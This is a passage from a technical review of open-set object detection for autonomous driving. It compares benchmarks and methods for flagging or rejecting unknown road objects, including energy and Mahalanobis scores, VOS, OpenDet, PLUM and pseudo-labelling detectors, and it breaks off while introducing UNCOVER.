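In 2024, Bunel and colleagues compared four detectors on 5,000 CODA images. The original set has only 1,500 images, so they must have used an extension that Li and colleagues announced with their paper. The extension adds 8,711 images and more than 28,000 objects. All four detectors learned their known classes from COCO's everyday photographs.

The paper introduces two of the detectors, both based on Faster R-CNN. In the first, OS Faster-RCNN, the proposal network learns to predict how well a candidate box fits an object, measured by IoU, instead of learning to separate labelled objects from everything else. If the classifier assigns a box to background but the predicted IoU is above 0.5, the detector labels the box "unknown".

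The second, ADOS, adds a score for whether the object stands on ground that road users can move on. For a box $B$, the detector considers a region $B_{\text{under}}$ around its base: the lower third of the box, enlarged by 30%, without the box itself. The score is the share of drivable pixels in that region:

$$\text{ORO} = \frac{\text{number of drivable pixels in } B_{\text{under}}}{\text{number of pixels in } B_{\text{under}}}.$$

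ADOS keeps an "unknown" box only if its score is above 0.4, which should remove boxes on windows and treetops. Segmentation labels supply the score during training, and the proposal network predicts it afterwards, so no one has to label unknown objects. ADOS keeps at most ten "unknown" boxes per image and drops any that overlap a known detection by more than half.

Bunel and colleagues needed completely labeled images to measure precision, so they also tested on 400 street scenes they generated in CARLA, a driving simulator. They trained ADOS's new score on other CARLA images.

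| Detector | Unknown recall, CODA | A-OSE, CODA | Unknown recall, CARLA | Unknown precision, CARLA | A-OSE, CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN with flagging | 4% | 2,663 | 7% | 13% | 78 |
| ORE | 3% | 431 | 1% | 10% | 195 |
| OS Faster-RCNN | 10% | 2,339 | 11% | 16% | 30 |
| ADOS | 8% | 2,032 | 10% | 21% | 35 |

The best detector flagged 10% of the unknown objects in the CODA images, which were recorded on real roads. The road score, which Bunel and colleagues present as an improvement, lowered this recall to 8%. CODA lacks the labels needed to measure whether precision rose in return. The only evidence that the score helps is a rise in precision from 16% to 21% in the simulator where ADOS learned it.

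ADOS was also worse than Faster R-CNN at detecting known classes, with an average precision on COCO of 24% against 43%. Bunel and colleagues claim in the abstract that ADOS performs as well on known objects as an ordinary detector, but this is true only in the sense that switching the "unknown" output on or off does not change a given detector's boxes for known objects. They acknowledge that ADOS is not good enough for a system with safety implications.

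ORE has by far the lowest A-OSE on CODA, but mostly because it makes few detections. It found 26% of the known objects, against 39% to 44% for the other three detectors. The paper doesn't give the number of unknown objects, so the A-OSE values can't be converted to exact shares. If the 5,000 images average a little over three objects each, as those in the extension do, they contain about 16,000 in total. Very roughly, Faster R-CNN would then have mislabelled 17% of them, flagged 4% and ignored 79%, while ORE would have mislabelled 3%, flagged 3% and ignored 94%.

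### The same split in simulated streets

SDAC is also a CARLA dataset, so its scenes are simulated. Its advantage is that the objects can be changed while the streets stay the same. Gong and colleagues trained detectors on simulated scenes with four known classes (car, person, motorcycle and bicycle) and tested them on two sets of unknown objects. The 377 images of TruckBus each contain one truck or bus in the drivable area. The 375 images of Props contain one to three smaller obstacles, such as boxes and cones, on the road ahead.

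| Detector | Unknown AP, TruckBus | A-OSE, TruckBus | Unknown AP, Props | A-OSE, Props |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORE | 0.04 | 284 | 0.02 or less | 77 to 79 |
| OpenDet | 55.5 | 252 | 5.3 | 51 |

If A-OSE counts objects here, ORE mislabelled 75% of the trucks and buses and OpenDet 67%. It also means that ORE mislabelled at most 21% of the obstacles and OpenDet at most 14%, because the set has at least 375 of them. Montoya and colleagues found the same difference between similar and dissimilar objects in photographs, but in SDAC an unfamiliar kind of picture can't explain it.

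OpenDet's result on TruckBus also suggests many double labels. To reach an unknown AP of 55.5, it must have put an "unknown" box on at least 55% of the objects. Since 67% of the objects had a known label, at least a fifth must have had both.

ORE did badly even though Gong and colleagues fitted its score distributions on labelled examples of the unknown objects. The distributions for known and unknown objects differed clearly, but most of the boxes used for fitting had such low confidence that the detector discarded them at test time.

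A third SDAC test covers known objects in unusual positions, which also meet CODA's novelty criterion. Gong and colleagues placed overturned vehicles and people lying on the road in front of the car. Faster R-CNN's average precision was 59.5% over the known classes in normal scenes but 0.2% for the people on the ground, presumably because everyone in the training images was standing. Rotating and flipping the training images raised the figure for people on the ground to 21.7%. Two other detectors gained much less and stayed below 8%. Tests that cover only unfamiliar classes will miss this failure.

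### Newer recordings

Open-set detectors have improved on other tests since the 2022 scores. *UADet* (2024) reports an unknown recall of up to 62.7% on benchmarks built from COCO photographs, where ORE reached 4.9% at best. A detector can raise its recall by predicting more "unknown" boxes, as the comparison with RandBox showed, but this alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. A current detector would therefore probably beat ORE's 3.4% on CODA. No published result confirms this, because later work with CODA images has measured other things. *VLM-C4L* (2025) reports average precision and recall on 2,509 foggy and 1,202 glaring images that a vision-language model picked from the extended CODA, so its scores reflect weather and light more than unfamiliar objects. The workshop report *ECCV 2024 W-CODA* (2025) lists topics such as scene generation, language models and end-to-end driving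 alongside detection, so part of the field has moved on from the question CODA was built to answer.

Newer datasets with boxes offer better material but no direct replacement. For *COOOL*, AlShami, Kalita and colleagues (2024) annotated over 200 dashcam videos frame by frame. The videos show kangaroos, wild boars, plastic bags and smoke as well as ordinary traffic. There are more than 100,000 boxes on vehicles and 40,000 on animals, though an animal in view for 100 frames contributes 100 boxes. More than 10,000 boxes are smaller than 50 by 50 pixels, which matters for early warning because distant hazards look small. AlShami and colleagues describe the videos as high-resolution, but *Zero-shot Hazard Identification in Autonomous Driving* (2024), a paper on a competition entry, calls them relatively low in quality.

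Entrants in COOOL's competition receive the boxes and have to say which of them is the hazard, what it is and when the driver started to react. The simplest baseline picks the box closest to the centre of the image. Because the boxes are given, the competition does not test detection, and ignored unknowns can't occur. An evaluator could instead withhold the boxes and use them to score a detector. The videos also mark the driver's reaction time, so the evaluator could check whether the detector found the hazard before the driver reacted. *2COOOL* (2025), the proposal for a follow-up workshop, also presents COOOL as a way to measure how well models cope with hazards absent from training.

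*TruckDrive* (Ghilotti, Palladin and colleagues, 2026) provides bounding boxes for objects up to a kilometre ahead of a lorry on American highways. One of its nine classes, "road obstructions", covers lost cargo, potholes and cones. The detectors are trained on this class, so the results do not measure open-set detection, but they do show how precision falls with distance. The best of four detectors had an average precision over all classes of 63.9% within 50 metres, 43.2% between 150 and 250 metres, and 15.3% beyond 250 metres. A loaded lorry at 120 km/h needs 150 to 200 metres or more to stop. If detectors lose this much precision on classes they were trained on, they are unlikely to do better on unknown objects at those distances.

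*nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 20,000 clips of rare situations, but it tests reasoning and planning, not whether a detector finds the object. A vision-language model rated the difficulty of recorded drives, and people confirmed about 82% of its choices. A clip entered the set only if the unusual event changed how the vehicle behaved, for example by making it brake or change lane. This rule would leave out a clip in which the vehicle failed to notice an unknown object, such as a mattress, and drove past or over it without reacting, unless a safety driver stepped in.

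Balanced datasets have the same problem. *Safety4DM* (2026) describes RoadRisk, a set of 6,000 images with questions and answers. Its obstacle images come from the web and from Lost and Found, an obstacle detection dataset. RoadRisk's strict balance of road conditions helps training but removes any information about how often an obstacle occurs.

### Failures per kilometre

No dataset gives the number a safety engineer would like to know, which is how many kilometres a vehicle drives between unknown objects that its detector ignores or mislabels. CODA's recall is the share of selected objects that a detector found, so the 12.8% does not depend on how often vehicles meet such objects.

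The closest figure to a frequency is the 0.1% of ONCE images that ended up in CODA, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that corner cases are rare. It is a poor estimate. The pipeline missed more than half of the large rare objects in KITTI at an IoU of 0.5, so the filters probably discarded many ONCE images that contained rare objects. Labelling a random sample of the discarded images would show roughly how many. The figure also counts images rather than objects or distance driven, and a vehicle waiting at roadworks can record many images of the same cone.

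Measuring missed objects per kilometre requires continuous drives that nobody selected for interest, with a label on every unknown object in the vehicle's path. The tester would run the detector on the whole drive and count each object once, as missed if the detector didn't find it in time for the vehicle to stop. CODA can't be used for this because it consists of single images. TruckDrive has 3,828 sequences with an average length of 500 metres, or about 1,900 kilometres in all, but its annotators concentrated on frames with complex interactions and edge cases, and the paper doesn't report missed objects per kilometre.

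The distance driven also limits what a test can show. If a detector missed no unknown object over 1,900 unselected kilometres, the tester could conclude with 95% confidence only that it misses one less often than about once every 640 kilometres, because zero events in $n$ kilometres rule out rates above roughly $3/n$ per kilometre. A car that covers 15,000 kilometres a year could still have such a failure about twice a month.

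## Rejecting a wrong known label

A mislabelled unknown already has a box, so only its label needs correcting. Most methods compute a second score for each box that passes the operating threshold. If this score suggests the object is unfamiliar, the method replaces the known label with "unknown" and keeps the box. The score can come from the detector's logits, from the features it computes inside the box, or from an output that developers add in training.

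### Softmax and energy scores

The simplest score is the highest softmax score over the known classes, $\max_c p_c$. It requires no retraining and no extra data beyond a set of known objects for choosing the threshold. Its weakness is that the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The energy score also uses their overall level:

$$E = -\log \sum_{k} \exp(s_k),$$

where $s_k$ is the logit of known class $k$. A box with large logits has a low (strongly negative) energy, and a box that fits no class well has a higher one.

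In the invented example below, one box lies on a cyclist and the other on a deer. The example omits the background output to keep the arithmetic short.

| Object | Car logit | Truck logit | Pedestrian logit | Cyclist logit | Highest softmax score | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 0.94 | −6.06 |
| Deer | −4 | −4 | −2 | 1 | 0.94 | −1.06 |

Each logit for the deer's box is 5 lower than the corresponding logit for the cyclist's box. The factor $e^{-5}$ appears in the numerator and denominator of the softmax and cancels, so the detector labels both boxes "cyclist" with a score of 0.94. The deer's energy is exactly 5 higher. If 95% of known objects have an energy below −3, a threshold at −3 keeps the cyclist's label and rejects the deer's.

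Real detectors separate the two less cleanly. Adding a constant to every logit leaves the usual softmax training loss unchanged, so ordinary training doesn't control the overall level of the logits, which the energy score measures. *VOS* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tested both scores on a Faster R-CNN trained on BDD100K. With the threshold set to keep 95% of the boxes on driving images, the softmax score still passed 81% of the boxes on COCO photographs as known, and the energy score passed 60%.

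Energy can also lose its advantage with a different detector. Montoya and colleagues applied the same scores to three detectors trained on BDD100K. The table gives the percentage of unknown objects in the cleaned COCO photographs that each combination of detector and score mislabelled, and the percentage it flagged. It also includes two distance scores explained below.

| Score | Faster R-CNN, mislabelled | Faster R-CNN, flagged | YOLOv8, mislabelled | YOLOv8, flagged | RT-DETR, mislabelled | RT-DETR, flagged |
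|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax | 3.3 | 1.9 | 4.6 | 1.0 | 15.4 | 11.8 |
| Energy | 2.0 | 3.0 | 5.3 | 0.4 | 28.6 | 0.0 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 2.0 | 3.1 | | | 0.2 | 25.0 |
| Nearest neighbour | 1.9 | 3.2 | | | 0.4 | 24.8 |

On RT-DETR, the energy score flagged none of the unknown objects, probably because YOLOv8 and RT-DETR score each class with its own sigmoid. If the top logit is 1 and the other nine are about −5, the energy is −1.02, almost exactly the negative of the top logit. Thresholding the energy then repeats the confidence check that the box has already passed. A developer should therefore test a score on the detector that will use it rather than rely on a ranking measured on Faster R-CNN.

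### Distance from the known classes

Before the last layer turns them into logits, the features of a box are a list of perhaps a thousand numbers. A distance score compares this list with the features of known objects from the training set. The Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class is

$$d = \min_k \,(h - \mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu_k),$$

where $h$ is the feature vector of the box, $\mu_k$ is the mean feature vector of class $k$, and $\Sigma$ is a covariance matrix shared by all classes. The matrix scales each direction by how much known objects vary along it. A deviation of 3 in a direction with a standard deviation of 3 adds only 1 to $d$, while a deviation of 2 in a direction with a standard deviation of 0.5 adds 16.

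The Mahalanobis distance assumes that each class forms a single cloud of features and that all the clouds have the same shape. A nearest-neighbour score drops these assumptions and measures the distance to the closest training features, so the training features must be stored and searched. Neither score requires retraining or labelled unknown objects.

The results depend heavily on the data. Du and colleagues measured an AUROC of 59% for the Mahalanobis distance on COCO photographs with Faster R-CNN trained on PASCAL VOC, which is only slightly better than guessing. The Mahalanobis distance reached 85% with the same design trained on BDD100K, and Montoya and colleagues measured 99% with RT-DETR.

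The layer that supplies the features also matters. Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, point out that training only pushes a network to keep information that helps tell the known classes apart. The later layers may therefore have discarded what distinguishes a deer from a cyclist. In their tests on two detector designs, distances worked best on the last features before the layers built specifically for the known classes. Montoya and colleagues' results are consistent with this. On Faster R-CNN trained on BDD100K, the Mahalanobis distance on late features let 49% of the boxes on COCO photographs pass as known, while LaRD, which uses an inner layer, let 16% pass. The LaRD figure is slightly optimistic because it is the best of three variants.

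High figures on BDD100K may also reflect differences between the images more than between the objects. The known objects come from street scenes and the unknown ones from general photographs. Features pooled inside a box still contain some information about its surroundings, so a score could separate the two sets by recognising a street scene. Lee and colleagues propose checking for this by computing the AUROC on background boxes that contain no object. It should be 50%, and any other value means that the score is partly sorting images. On a real road, the deer and the cyclist appear in the same kind of image, so a score that depends on differences between images would do worse there than in the benchmark.

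### Class centres and Gaussian mixtures

Miller and colleagues measure familiarity in the space of logits and change the training so that each known class occupies a compact region. Their method, GMM-Det, gives every class a fixed centre. With four classes, the centre for cyclist is $(-\alpha, -\alpha, -\alpha, \alpha)$, with the positive value in the cyclist position. An extra loss, called the anchor loss, is the distance between the logits $\mathbf{l}$ of a labelled object and the centre of its class $y$:

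$$\mathcal{L}_A = \lVert \mathbf{l} - \mathbf{c}_y \rVert_2.$$

The usual loss only requires the correct logit to be high and the others low, while the anchor loss also sets how high and how low they should be. Miller and colleagues add it to the classification loss with a weight of 0.1 or 0.05.

After training, they collect the logits of training objects that the detector localised well and labelled correctly with a confidence of at least 0.7. They fit a Gaussian mixture model to each class, which describes the class as a sum of several bell-shaped clusters. One round cluster per class did much worse, presumably because the same class covers different varieties, viewpoints and sizes. At test time, the score of a box is its log-likelihood under the class that fits best:

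$$\max_i \log \sum_{j} \pi_{i,j}\, \mathcal{N}(\mathbf{l};\, \boldsymbol{\mu}_{i,j}, \boldsymbol{\Sigma}_{i,j}),$$

where $\pi_{i,j}$, $\boldsymbol{\mu}_{i,j}$ and $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}_{i,j}$ are the weight, mean and covariance of cluster $j$ of class $i$. A box with a low likelihood under every class loses its label.

The method needs no labelled unknown objects. Miller and colleagues choose the number of clusters using known objects that the detector confused with another known class, which stand in for unknown ones. The method slows detection only slightly. Faster R-CNN took 35.6 milliseconds per image without it and 38.9 with it, while an ensemble of five detectors, a common alternative, took 208.

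Miller and colleagues report how many correct detections remain when the threshold removes 95% of the wrong labels on unknown objects. For Faster R-CNN on their PASCAL VOC split, 47% remained with the plain confidence score and 70% with GMM-Det. On COCO the figures were 57% and 70%. This is a clear improvement, but a vehicle that lost 30% of its correct labels would be unusable. They did not test on driving data. The requirement of 0.7 confidence could also cause trouble on roads, because distant and half-hidden pedestrians tend to score lower and would be underrepresented in the fitted clusters.

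The method also helps identify likely errors with little extra computation. When the class with the highest confidence differed from the class with the highest likelihood, the detection was wrong in 75% to 97% of cases.

### VOS: training on artificial outliers

VOS trains the energy score directly. Real unknown objects are hard to collect, so Du and colleagues create artificial ones among the features, without generating any images:

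1. During training, store the features of 1,000 recent objects from each known class. Compute the mean of each class and a shared covariance.
2. For each class, draw 10,000 random feature vectors from the resulting Gaussian distribution and keep the least likely one. This vector lies at the edge of the class.
3. Pass it through the detector's last layer to obtain logits, and compute the energy.
4. Train a small network $\phi$ to turn energy into a probability that the box is known.

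The probability and the loss are

$$p_{\text{known}} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(\phi(E))}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log p_{\text{known}} \text{ on real objects}, \quad -\log(1 - p_{\text{known}}) \text{ on outliers}.$$

The loss pushes the energies of real objects and outliers apart, so the overall level of the logits helps distinguish them. VOS also learns a weight for each class in the energy formula, because driving data contains far more cars than trains.

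VOS requires retraining the detector but needs no outside images. With a detector trained on BDD100K, it reduced the share of boxes accepted as known from 60% to 44% on COCO photographs and from 55% to 36% on OpenImages photographs. Average precision on the known classes stayed almost the same (31.3% against 31.2%).

The choice of outliers matters, but perhaps less than the method's name suggests. On PASCAL VOC, the energy score of an ordinary detector had an AUROC of 83.7%. Training with random noise as outliers raised it to 86.0%, and sampling outliers at the class edges raised it to 88.7%. Real outlier photographs did slightly better, at 90.2%. Background boxes from the training images reached at most 77.3%, which Du and colleagues attribute to the boxes' similarity to known objects.

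VOS improved driving detectors only slightly when Montoya and colleagues counted objects instead of boxes. Compared with the energy score on an ordinary Faster R-CNN, VOS reduced the share of mislabelled objects on COCO photographs from 2.0% to 1.8% and raised the share flagged from 3.0% to 4.7%. Lee and colleagues cite an analysis in which most of the VOS advantage disappeared when the known and unknown objects both came from COCO. Some of the published improvement may therefore come from differences between datasets.

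Later methods use images as outliers. According to Lee and colleagues, SyncOOD trains on outliers from generative models. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) applies synthetic outliers to street scenes.

### OpenDet: making room for an "unknown" output

OpenDet, from Han and colleagues, adds an "unknown" output to Faster R-CNN and trains it without any unknown objects. Known objects form dense clusters in feature space and unknown ones tend to fall between them, so one part of the training makes the clusters tighter and another assigns the space around them to "unknown".

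For the first part, a small additional network reduces the features of each candidate box to 128 numbers. A contrastive loss trains these numbers to be similar to stored examples of the same class and different from those of other classes. The memory holds 256 examples per class, so examples of cars cannot displace those of rarer classes. Developers discard the additional network after training, so it adds no computation at test time.

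The second part has to train an output for which there are no examples. For a labelled object of class $c^*$, Han and colleagues remove the logit of the correct class and compute the softmax score of "unknown" among the remaining outputs:

$$p'_u = \frac{\exp(s_u)}{\sum_{j \neq c^*} \exp(s_j)}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{UP} = -(1 - p_{c^*})\, p_{c^*} \log p'_u.$$

The ordinary loss trains the detector to score the correct class highest, and this loss trains it to score "unknown" second highest. The weight $(1 - p_{c^*})\,p_{c^*}$ is largest when the correct class scores 0.5 and close to zero when the detector is certain.

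Suppose a labelled cyclist has logits of 3 for cyclist, 2 for pedestrian, 2 for background, 0.5 for car, and 0 for both truck and "unknown". Cyclist scores 0.52, and "unknown" scores only 0.05 when the cyclist logit is left out, so the loss is 0.73 and training raises the "unknown" logit. After many such examples, "unknown" ranks just behind the correct class on uncertain boxes. A deer that looks almost as much like a cyclist as real cyclists do can then score higher for "unknown" than for cyclist. Han and colleagues apply the loss only to the most uncertain boxes in each batch, three on labelled objects and three on background, because applying it to all boxes reduced accuracy on known classes.

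On the benchmark with PASCAL VOC and COCO images, the contrastive loss alone reduced A-OSE from 16,433 to 15,162 but labelled no objects as unknown. The "unknown" output alone reduced A-OSE to 12,018 and reached an unknown AP of 14.3. Together they reduced A-OSE to 11,286 and reached an unknown AP of 14.9. Most of the effect comes from the "unknown" output, and the tighter clusters from the contrastive loss help a little.

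Han and colleagues report that OpenDet makes 25% to 35% fewer open-set errors than other detectors. But on this benchmark, raising the operating threshold of plain Faster R-CNN from 0.05 to 0.1 achieves more than four-fifths of OpenDet's reduction. The stronger argument for OpenDet is that it flags some unknown objects, which a threshold cannot do.

OpenDet needs full retraining but no calibration data or labelled unknown objects. The original paper has no driving results. In the OpenImagesRoad test described earlier, OpenDet's unknown AP fell sharply when known objects were also present. Han and colleagues mention a related weakness, that OpenDet sometimes labels poorly fitting boxes on known objects "unknown". Class-aware suppression doesn't remove these boxes, so a vehicle could receive both a "pedestrian" box and an "unknown" box for one person.

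### PLUM, the strongest recent score without retraining

Lee and colleagues' own method, PLUM, takes an existing detector and works in four steps:

1. Pool the features of the last backbone stage inside the box, average them, and scale the result to unit length.
2. Compute the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. The means and the covariance come from the detector's own boxes on half of the training images.
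3. Correct the distance for the area of the box.
4. Rank the result among reference boxes of similar size that also touch, or also don't touch, the image border.

In one example, the detector labels a giraffe "horse" with a confidence of 0.96. PLUM gives this box a rank of 0.002, meaning that almost every comparable known box fits its own class better than this box fits "horse". A real horse has a rank of 0.92.

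PLUM separates BDD100K street scenes from COCO photographs with an AUROC of 95.1% and from OpenImages photographs with 97.5%, the best results among the methods without an external model that Lee and colleagues compared. LaRD has similar values (96.6% and 97.7%) in Montoya and colleagues' tests, but on cleaned image sets, so the two can't be ranked. PLUM needs no retraining, outlier data or second pass through the network, so it suits a detector that a developer can't change. Neither paper measures how well its score rejects an unknown object, such as a deer, within BDD100K's own street scenes.

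### Setting the rejection threshold

The usual rule keeps 95% of known objects. A developer can set such a threshold as follows:

1. Run the detector at its operating threshold on labelled images that it didn't see in training.
2. Select the boxes that match a known object and have the right label, and compute their rejection scores.
3. Sort the scores from least to most familiar, and place the threshold so that 5% of the boxes are rejected. With 2,000 boxes, the 100 least familiar ones lose their label.
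4. Count the rejected boxes separately by class, size and lighting.

Training images are a poor choice for the first step because the detector fits them better than new images, so the threshold would probably reject more than 5% on the road. Miller and colleagues recommend validation images that represent the place where the detector will be used. If the developer has no examples from that place of unknown objects given wrong labels, Miller and colleagues suggest using confusions between known classes instead.

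The last step matters because the 5% is an average over all known objects. Suppose the 2,000 boxes are on 1,500 cars, 300 pedestrians and 200 cyclists, and the rejected ones are 40 cars, 45 pedestrians and 15 cyclists. This satisfies the rule, but 15% of pedestrians lose their label, compared with less than 3% of cars. Such an uneven split is plausible because pedestrians vary more in shape and clothing than cars do and are often small in the image.

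Lee and colleagues show the same problem with box size. In their illustration, known objects in small boxes lie farther from the class means than those in large boxes, and unknown objects lie 2 standard deviations farther out than known objects of the same size. A single threshold that keeps 95% of known objects overall rejects 10% of those in small boxes and none in large ones. It also rejects about three-quarters of the unknown objects in small boxes but almost none in large ones, which on a road would often be the closest to the camera. Separate thresholds for each size reject 5% of known objects and about 64% of unknown ones in both groups.

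The remedy is to rank each box only within its own group. If $r_1, \ldots, r_n$ are the scores of $n$ known reference boxes in the group and $S$ is the score of the new box, its rank is

$$u = \frac{1 + |\{i : r_i \le S\}|}{n + 1}.$$

Rejecting boxes with $u \le 0.05$ then withdraws at most 5% of correct labels in every group, whatever the distribution of the scores. Lee and colleagues group boxes by size and border contact, but a developer could also group them by predicted class and set a stricter limit for pedestrians. With $n$ reference boxes in a group, the lowest possible $u$ is $1/(n+1)$, so a rule that keeps 99.9% of correct pedestrian labels can reject a box only if its group has at least 999 reference pedestrians. The guarantee also assumes that new boxes come from the same conditions as the reference boxes, so a threshold set on daytime pedestrians has no guarantee at night.

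A rejection rule that keeps more known objects also lets more unknown ones through. *ICONIC-444* (2026), which presents a dataset for testing rejection scores, reports this effect in whole-image classification. Raising the share of known images kept from 95% to 99% increased the share of unknown images accepted by an average of 14% with one network and 19% with another.

When a detector rejects a correct pedestrian label, the box remains. The vehicle can still brake for the "unknown" object, but it can no longer use the label to predict that the object may walk. If the planning software discards "unknown" boxes as unreliable, the vehicle misses a person it had correctly detected. Tracking over several frames would correct occasional label losses, but the same person usually looks similar from one frame to the next, so someone who is half hidden or pushing a cart may lose the label in most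 frames.

Losing 5% of the correct labels also outweighs the benefit when unknown objects are rare. Suppose a detector correctly labels 10,000 known road users for every 20 unknown objects it mislabels. A score that keeps 95% of known objects and catches 84% of the wrong labels, roughly what LaRD achieved with Faster R-CNN on COCO photographs, corrects 17 of the 20 but also withdraws 500 correct labels. Only about one in thirty of the resulting "unknown" labels would belong to an unknown object. AUROC and FPR95 don't show this because they treat known and unknown objects as separate groups, so they don't depend on how rare the unknown ones are.

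### Objects that never had a box

A rejection score can flag an object only if the detector has drawn a box around it. For Faster R-CNN on the COCO photographs, replacing the softmax score with a perfect one would raise the share of objects flagged from 1.9% to only about 5%.

Montoya and colleagues note that a lower operating threshold would pass more boxes to the rejection scores and could uncover more unknown objects. It would also let through more weak boxes on shadows and road markings, and a rejection score would label many of them "unknown". OpenDet can recover some objects that a plain detector would treat as background, because Han and colleagues also train its "unknown" output on background boxes. It still needs the first network to propose a region around the object.

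## Finding objects the detector would otherwise ignore

Inkawhich points out that a detector cannot flag an object if it never proposes a region for it. A rejection score cannot fix this, so other methods change how a detector finds and ranks its boxes. While building one such method, NEST, Zhang and colleagues measured where a detector loses unknown objects. They traced 15,704 unknown objects through a version of their detector that could output only its 20 known classes. For 32.7% of the objects, no candidate box reached an IoU of 0.5, so at most 67.3% could be flagged as unknown. The detector gave all of these a known label, and it labeled trucks "car" in 66% of cases.

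To find an unknown object, a detector has to place a box accurately around it and score that box above boxes on road and sky. Ordinary training makes this harder because it treats unlabelled objects as background. One remedy is to label some unlabelled regions "unknown" during training. The other is to use the labelled objects to learn what objects in general look like.

### Guessing labels during training

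A pseudo-label is a label that the training program assigns without a person checking it. Joseph, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Open World Object Detection*, brought pseudo-labels to this task with a detector called ORE. ORE builds on Faster R-CNN, whose first network scores every proposed region for objectness regardless of class. ORE takes the proposals that overlap no labelled object and labels the few with the highest objectness scores "unknown".

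ORE needs these examples for a loss that separates the classes in feature space. Each class, including "unknown", has a prototype $p_i$, which is a running average of its features. For a feature vector $f$ from class $c$, the loss for each prototype is

$$\ell(f, p_i) = \begin{cases} D(f, p_i) & \text{if } i = c, \\ \max\{0,\ \Delta - D(f, p_i)\} & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $D$ is a distance. The loss pulls an object towards its own prototype and pushes it at least $\Delta$ away from the others.

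ORE uses the energy score to decide at test time whether a box is unknown. It fits the energy distributions on validation images with labelled unknown objects. Han and colleagues found that ORE also keeps training on these images. When they froze its parameters at that stage, average precision on the known classes was 54.0 instead of 58.5, and the detector labelled many known objects "unknown". ORE's published results therefore depended partly on labels for the kind of object it was supposed to discover.

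OW-DETR, a transformer-based successor, needs no such labels. According to *PROB* (2022), it takes the candidate boxes that match no labelled object, averages the strength of the image features inside each, and labels the five strongest "unknown". Ammar and colleagues kept this design for OW-DETR++ but took the features from DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels. They group image regions into clusters and keep only the clusters whose average attention is above the mean of the whole image.

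RandBox trains on random boxes instead of learned proposals, because a learned proposal network favours regions that look like known classes. It refines the boxes in six stages, ranks them by the sum of their scores for all known classes and for "unknown", and labels as "unknown" those near the top that match no labelled object. It treats all other unmatched boxes as background.

According to the survey *Open World Object Detection* (2024), methods in this family usually define their own objectness score for choosing the regions. The approach is still used in *Detecting Unknown Objects via Energy-based Separation for Open World Object Detection* (2026), whose detector trains its "unknown" output on a subset of the unmatched proposals.

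### One training image

Suppose annotators have labelled one car and one cyclist in a training image of a city street in low sun. The table lists seven boxes that match neither label, with invented objectness scores. The program labels the five highest-scoring boxes "unknown", as OW-DETR does.

| Box | Objectness | Label in training | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop front with a large sign | 0.71 | Unknown | No |
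| Rear half of the labelled car | 0.66 | Unknown | No |
| Traffic cone | 0.62 | Unknown | Yes |
| Sharp shadow of a tree on the road | 0.58 | Unknown | No |
| Litter bin | 0.55 | Unknown | Yes |
| Grey mattress on grey asphalt | 0.41 | Background | No |
| Patch of empty road | 0.20 | Background | Yes |

Suppose that before this training step the detector gives the shadow a score of 0.80 for background, 0.10 for "unknown" and 0.10 for the known classes combined. In ordinary training, the shadow would be a background example, and the loss would raise its background logit a little. With the "unknown" pseudo-label, a softmax loss instead raises the "unknown" logit in proportion to 0.90 and lowers the background logit in proportion to 0.80. After training on many images with strong shadows, the detector flags shadows as "unknown". It also learns to flag shop fronts and to put an extra "unknown"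 box on part of a car. The mattress is still labeled background, as in ordinary training, so the method doesn't help the detector find it.

The program always assigns five "unknown" labels, so on a picture of an empty motorway with no unlabelled objects, all five are wrong. RandBox can also reinforce its own mistakes, because its ranking includes the current "unknown" score. A shadow that has been labelled "unknown" once ranks higher the next time.

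Lv and colleagues report that existing methods often mistake background for unknown objects in this way, and blame this for both the many false alarms and the low recall. They are proposing a competing method, but the early detectors' low recall fits their explanation. On the usual benchmark, ORE detected 4.9% of the unknown objects, OW-DETR 7.5% and RandBox 10.6%.

Pseudo-labels also work only for objects that appear in the training images. *YOLOOC* argues that new classes may be missing from those images, and Lv and colleagues add that the unlabelled classes in any training set cover only a small part of the classes a detector could encounter.

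### Learning objectness from labelled objects

PROB dispenses with pseudo-labels. As *O1O* (2024) describes it, PROB fits one multivariate Gaussian to the features of all boxes that match a labelled object, whatever the class. The objectness of a new box with features $q$ depends on its distance from the centre:

$$S = \exp\!\left(-(q-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (q-\mu)\right).$$

PROB computes objectness from the Mahalanobis distance. A distance of 0.2 gives an objectness of 0.82, and a distance of 3 gives 0.05. The rejection scores use the same distance but measure it from the mean of each class, so a large distance means that the object is unfamiliar. PROB measures it from a single mean for all objects, and a large distance means that the box holds no object. A deer should be far from the cyclist mean but fairly close to the mean for all objects. An object that looks like nothing in the training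 set may be far from both, and PROB would then ignore it.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *REAL-OW*, combine the two approaches by using such a score as a graded pseudo-label, so that a doubtful region counts as only partly unknown. They also list the results of earlier detectors on the first stage of the common benchmark, which uses the 20 PASCAL VOC classes for training and adds COCO photographs for testing. The table shows some of these results alongside NEST's.

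| Detector | Unknown recall | Average precision, known classes |
|---|---|---|
| ORE | 4.9% | 56.0 |
| OW-DETR | 7.5% | 59.2 |
| RandBox | 10.6% | 61.8 |
| PROB | 19.4% | 59.5 |
| OrthogonalDet | 24.6% | 61.3 |
| NEST | 43.5% | 62.4 |

Recall rose about ninefold in five years, and accuracy on the known classes did not fall. The table leaves out how many "unknown" boxes each detector used.

*Unknown Sniffer for Object Detection* (2023) trains its objectness score on boxes that partly or fully overlap a labelled object, so the score does not learn directly from unlabelled regions. Because the number of unknown objects in an image is not known in advance, the method replaces the usual removal of duplicates with a step that divides the high-scoring boxes into groups and keeps one box from each. The paper also introduced COCO-OOD and COCO-Mixed, two small test sets in which people labelled unknown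 objects.

### UNCOVER and its results on road images

Schmarje, Sakmann and colleagues (2024), in *UNCOVER*, designed their detector for driving. It starts from YOLOX, a fast one-stage detector, and has two additions. The first is an occupancy score, which the detector learns to predict for each box. The training target is the share of the predicted box $b$ that labelled objects cover:

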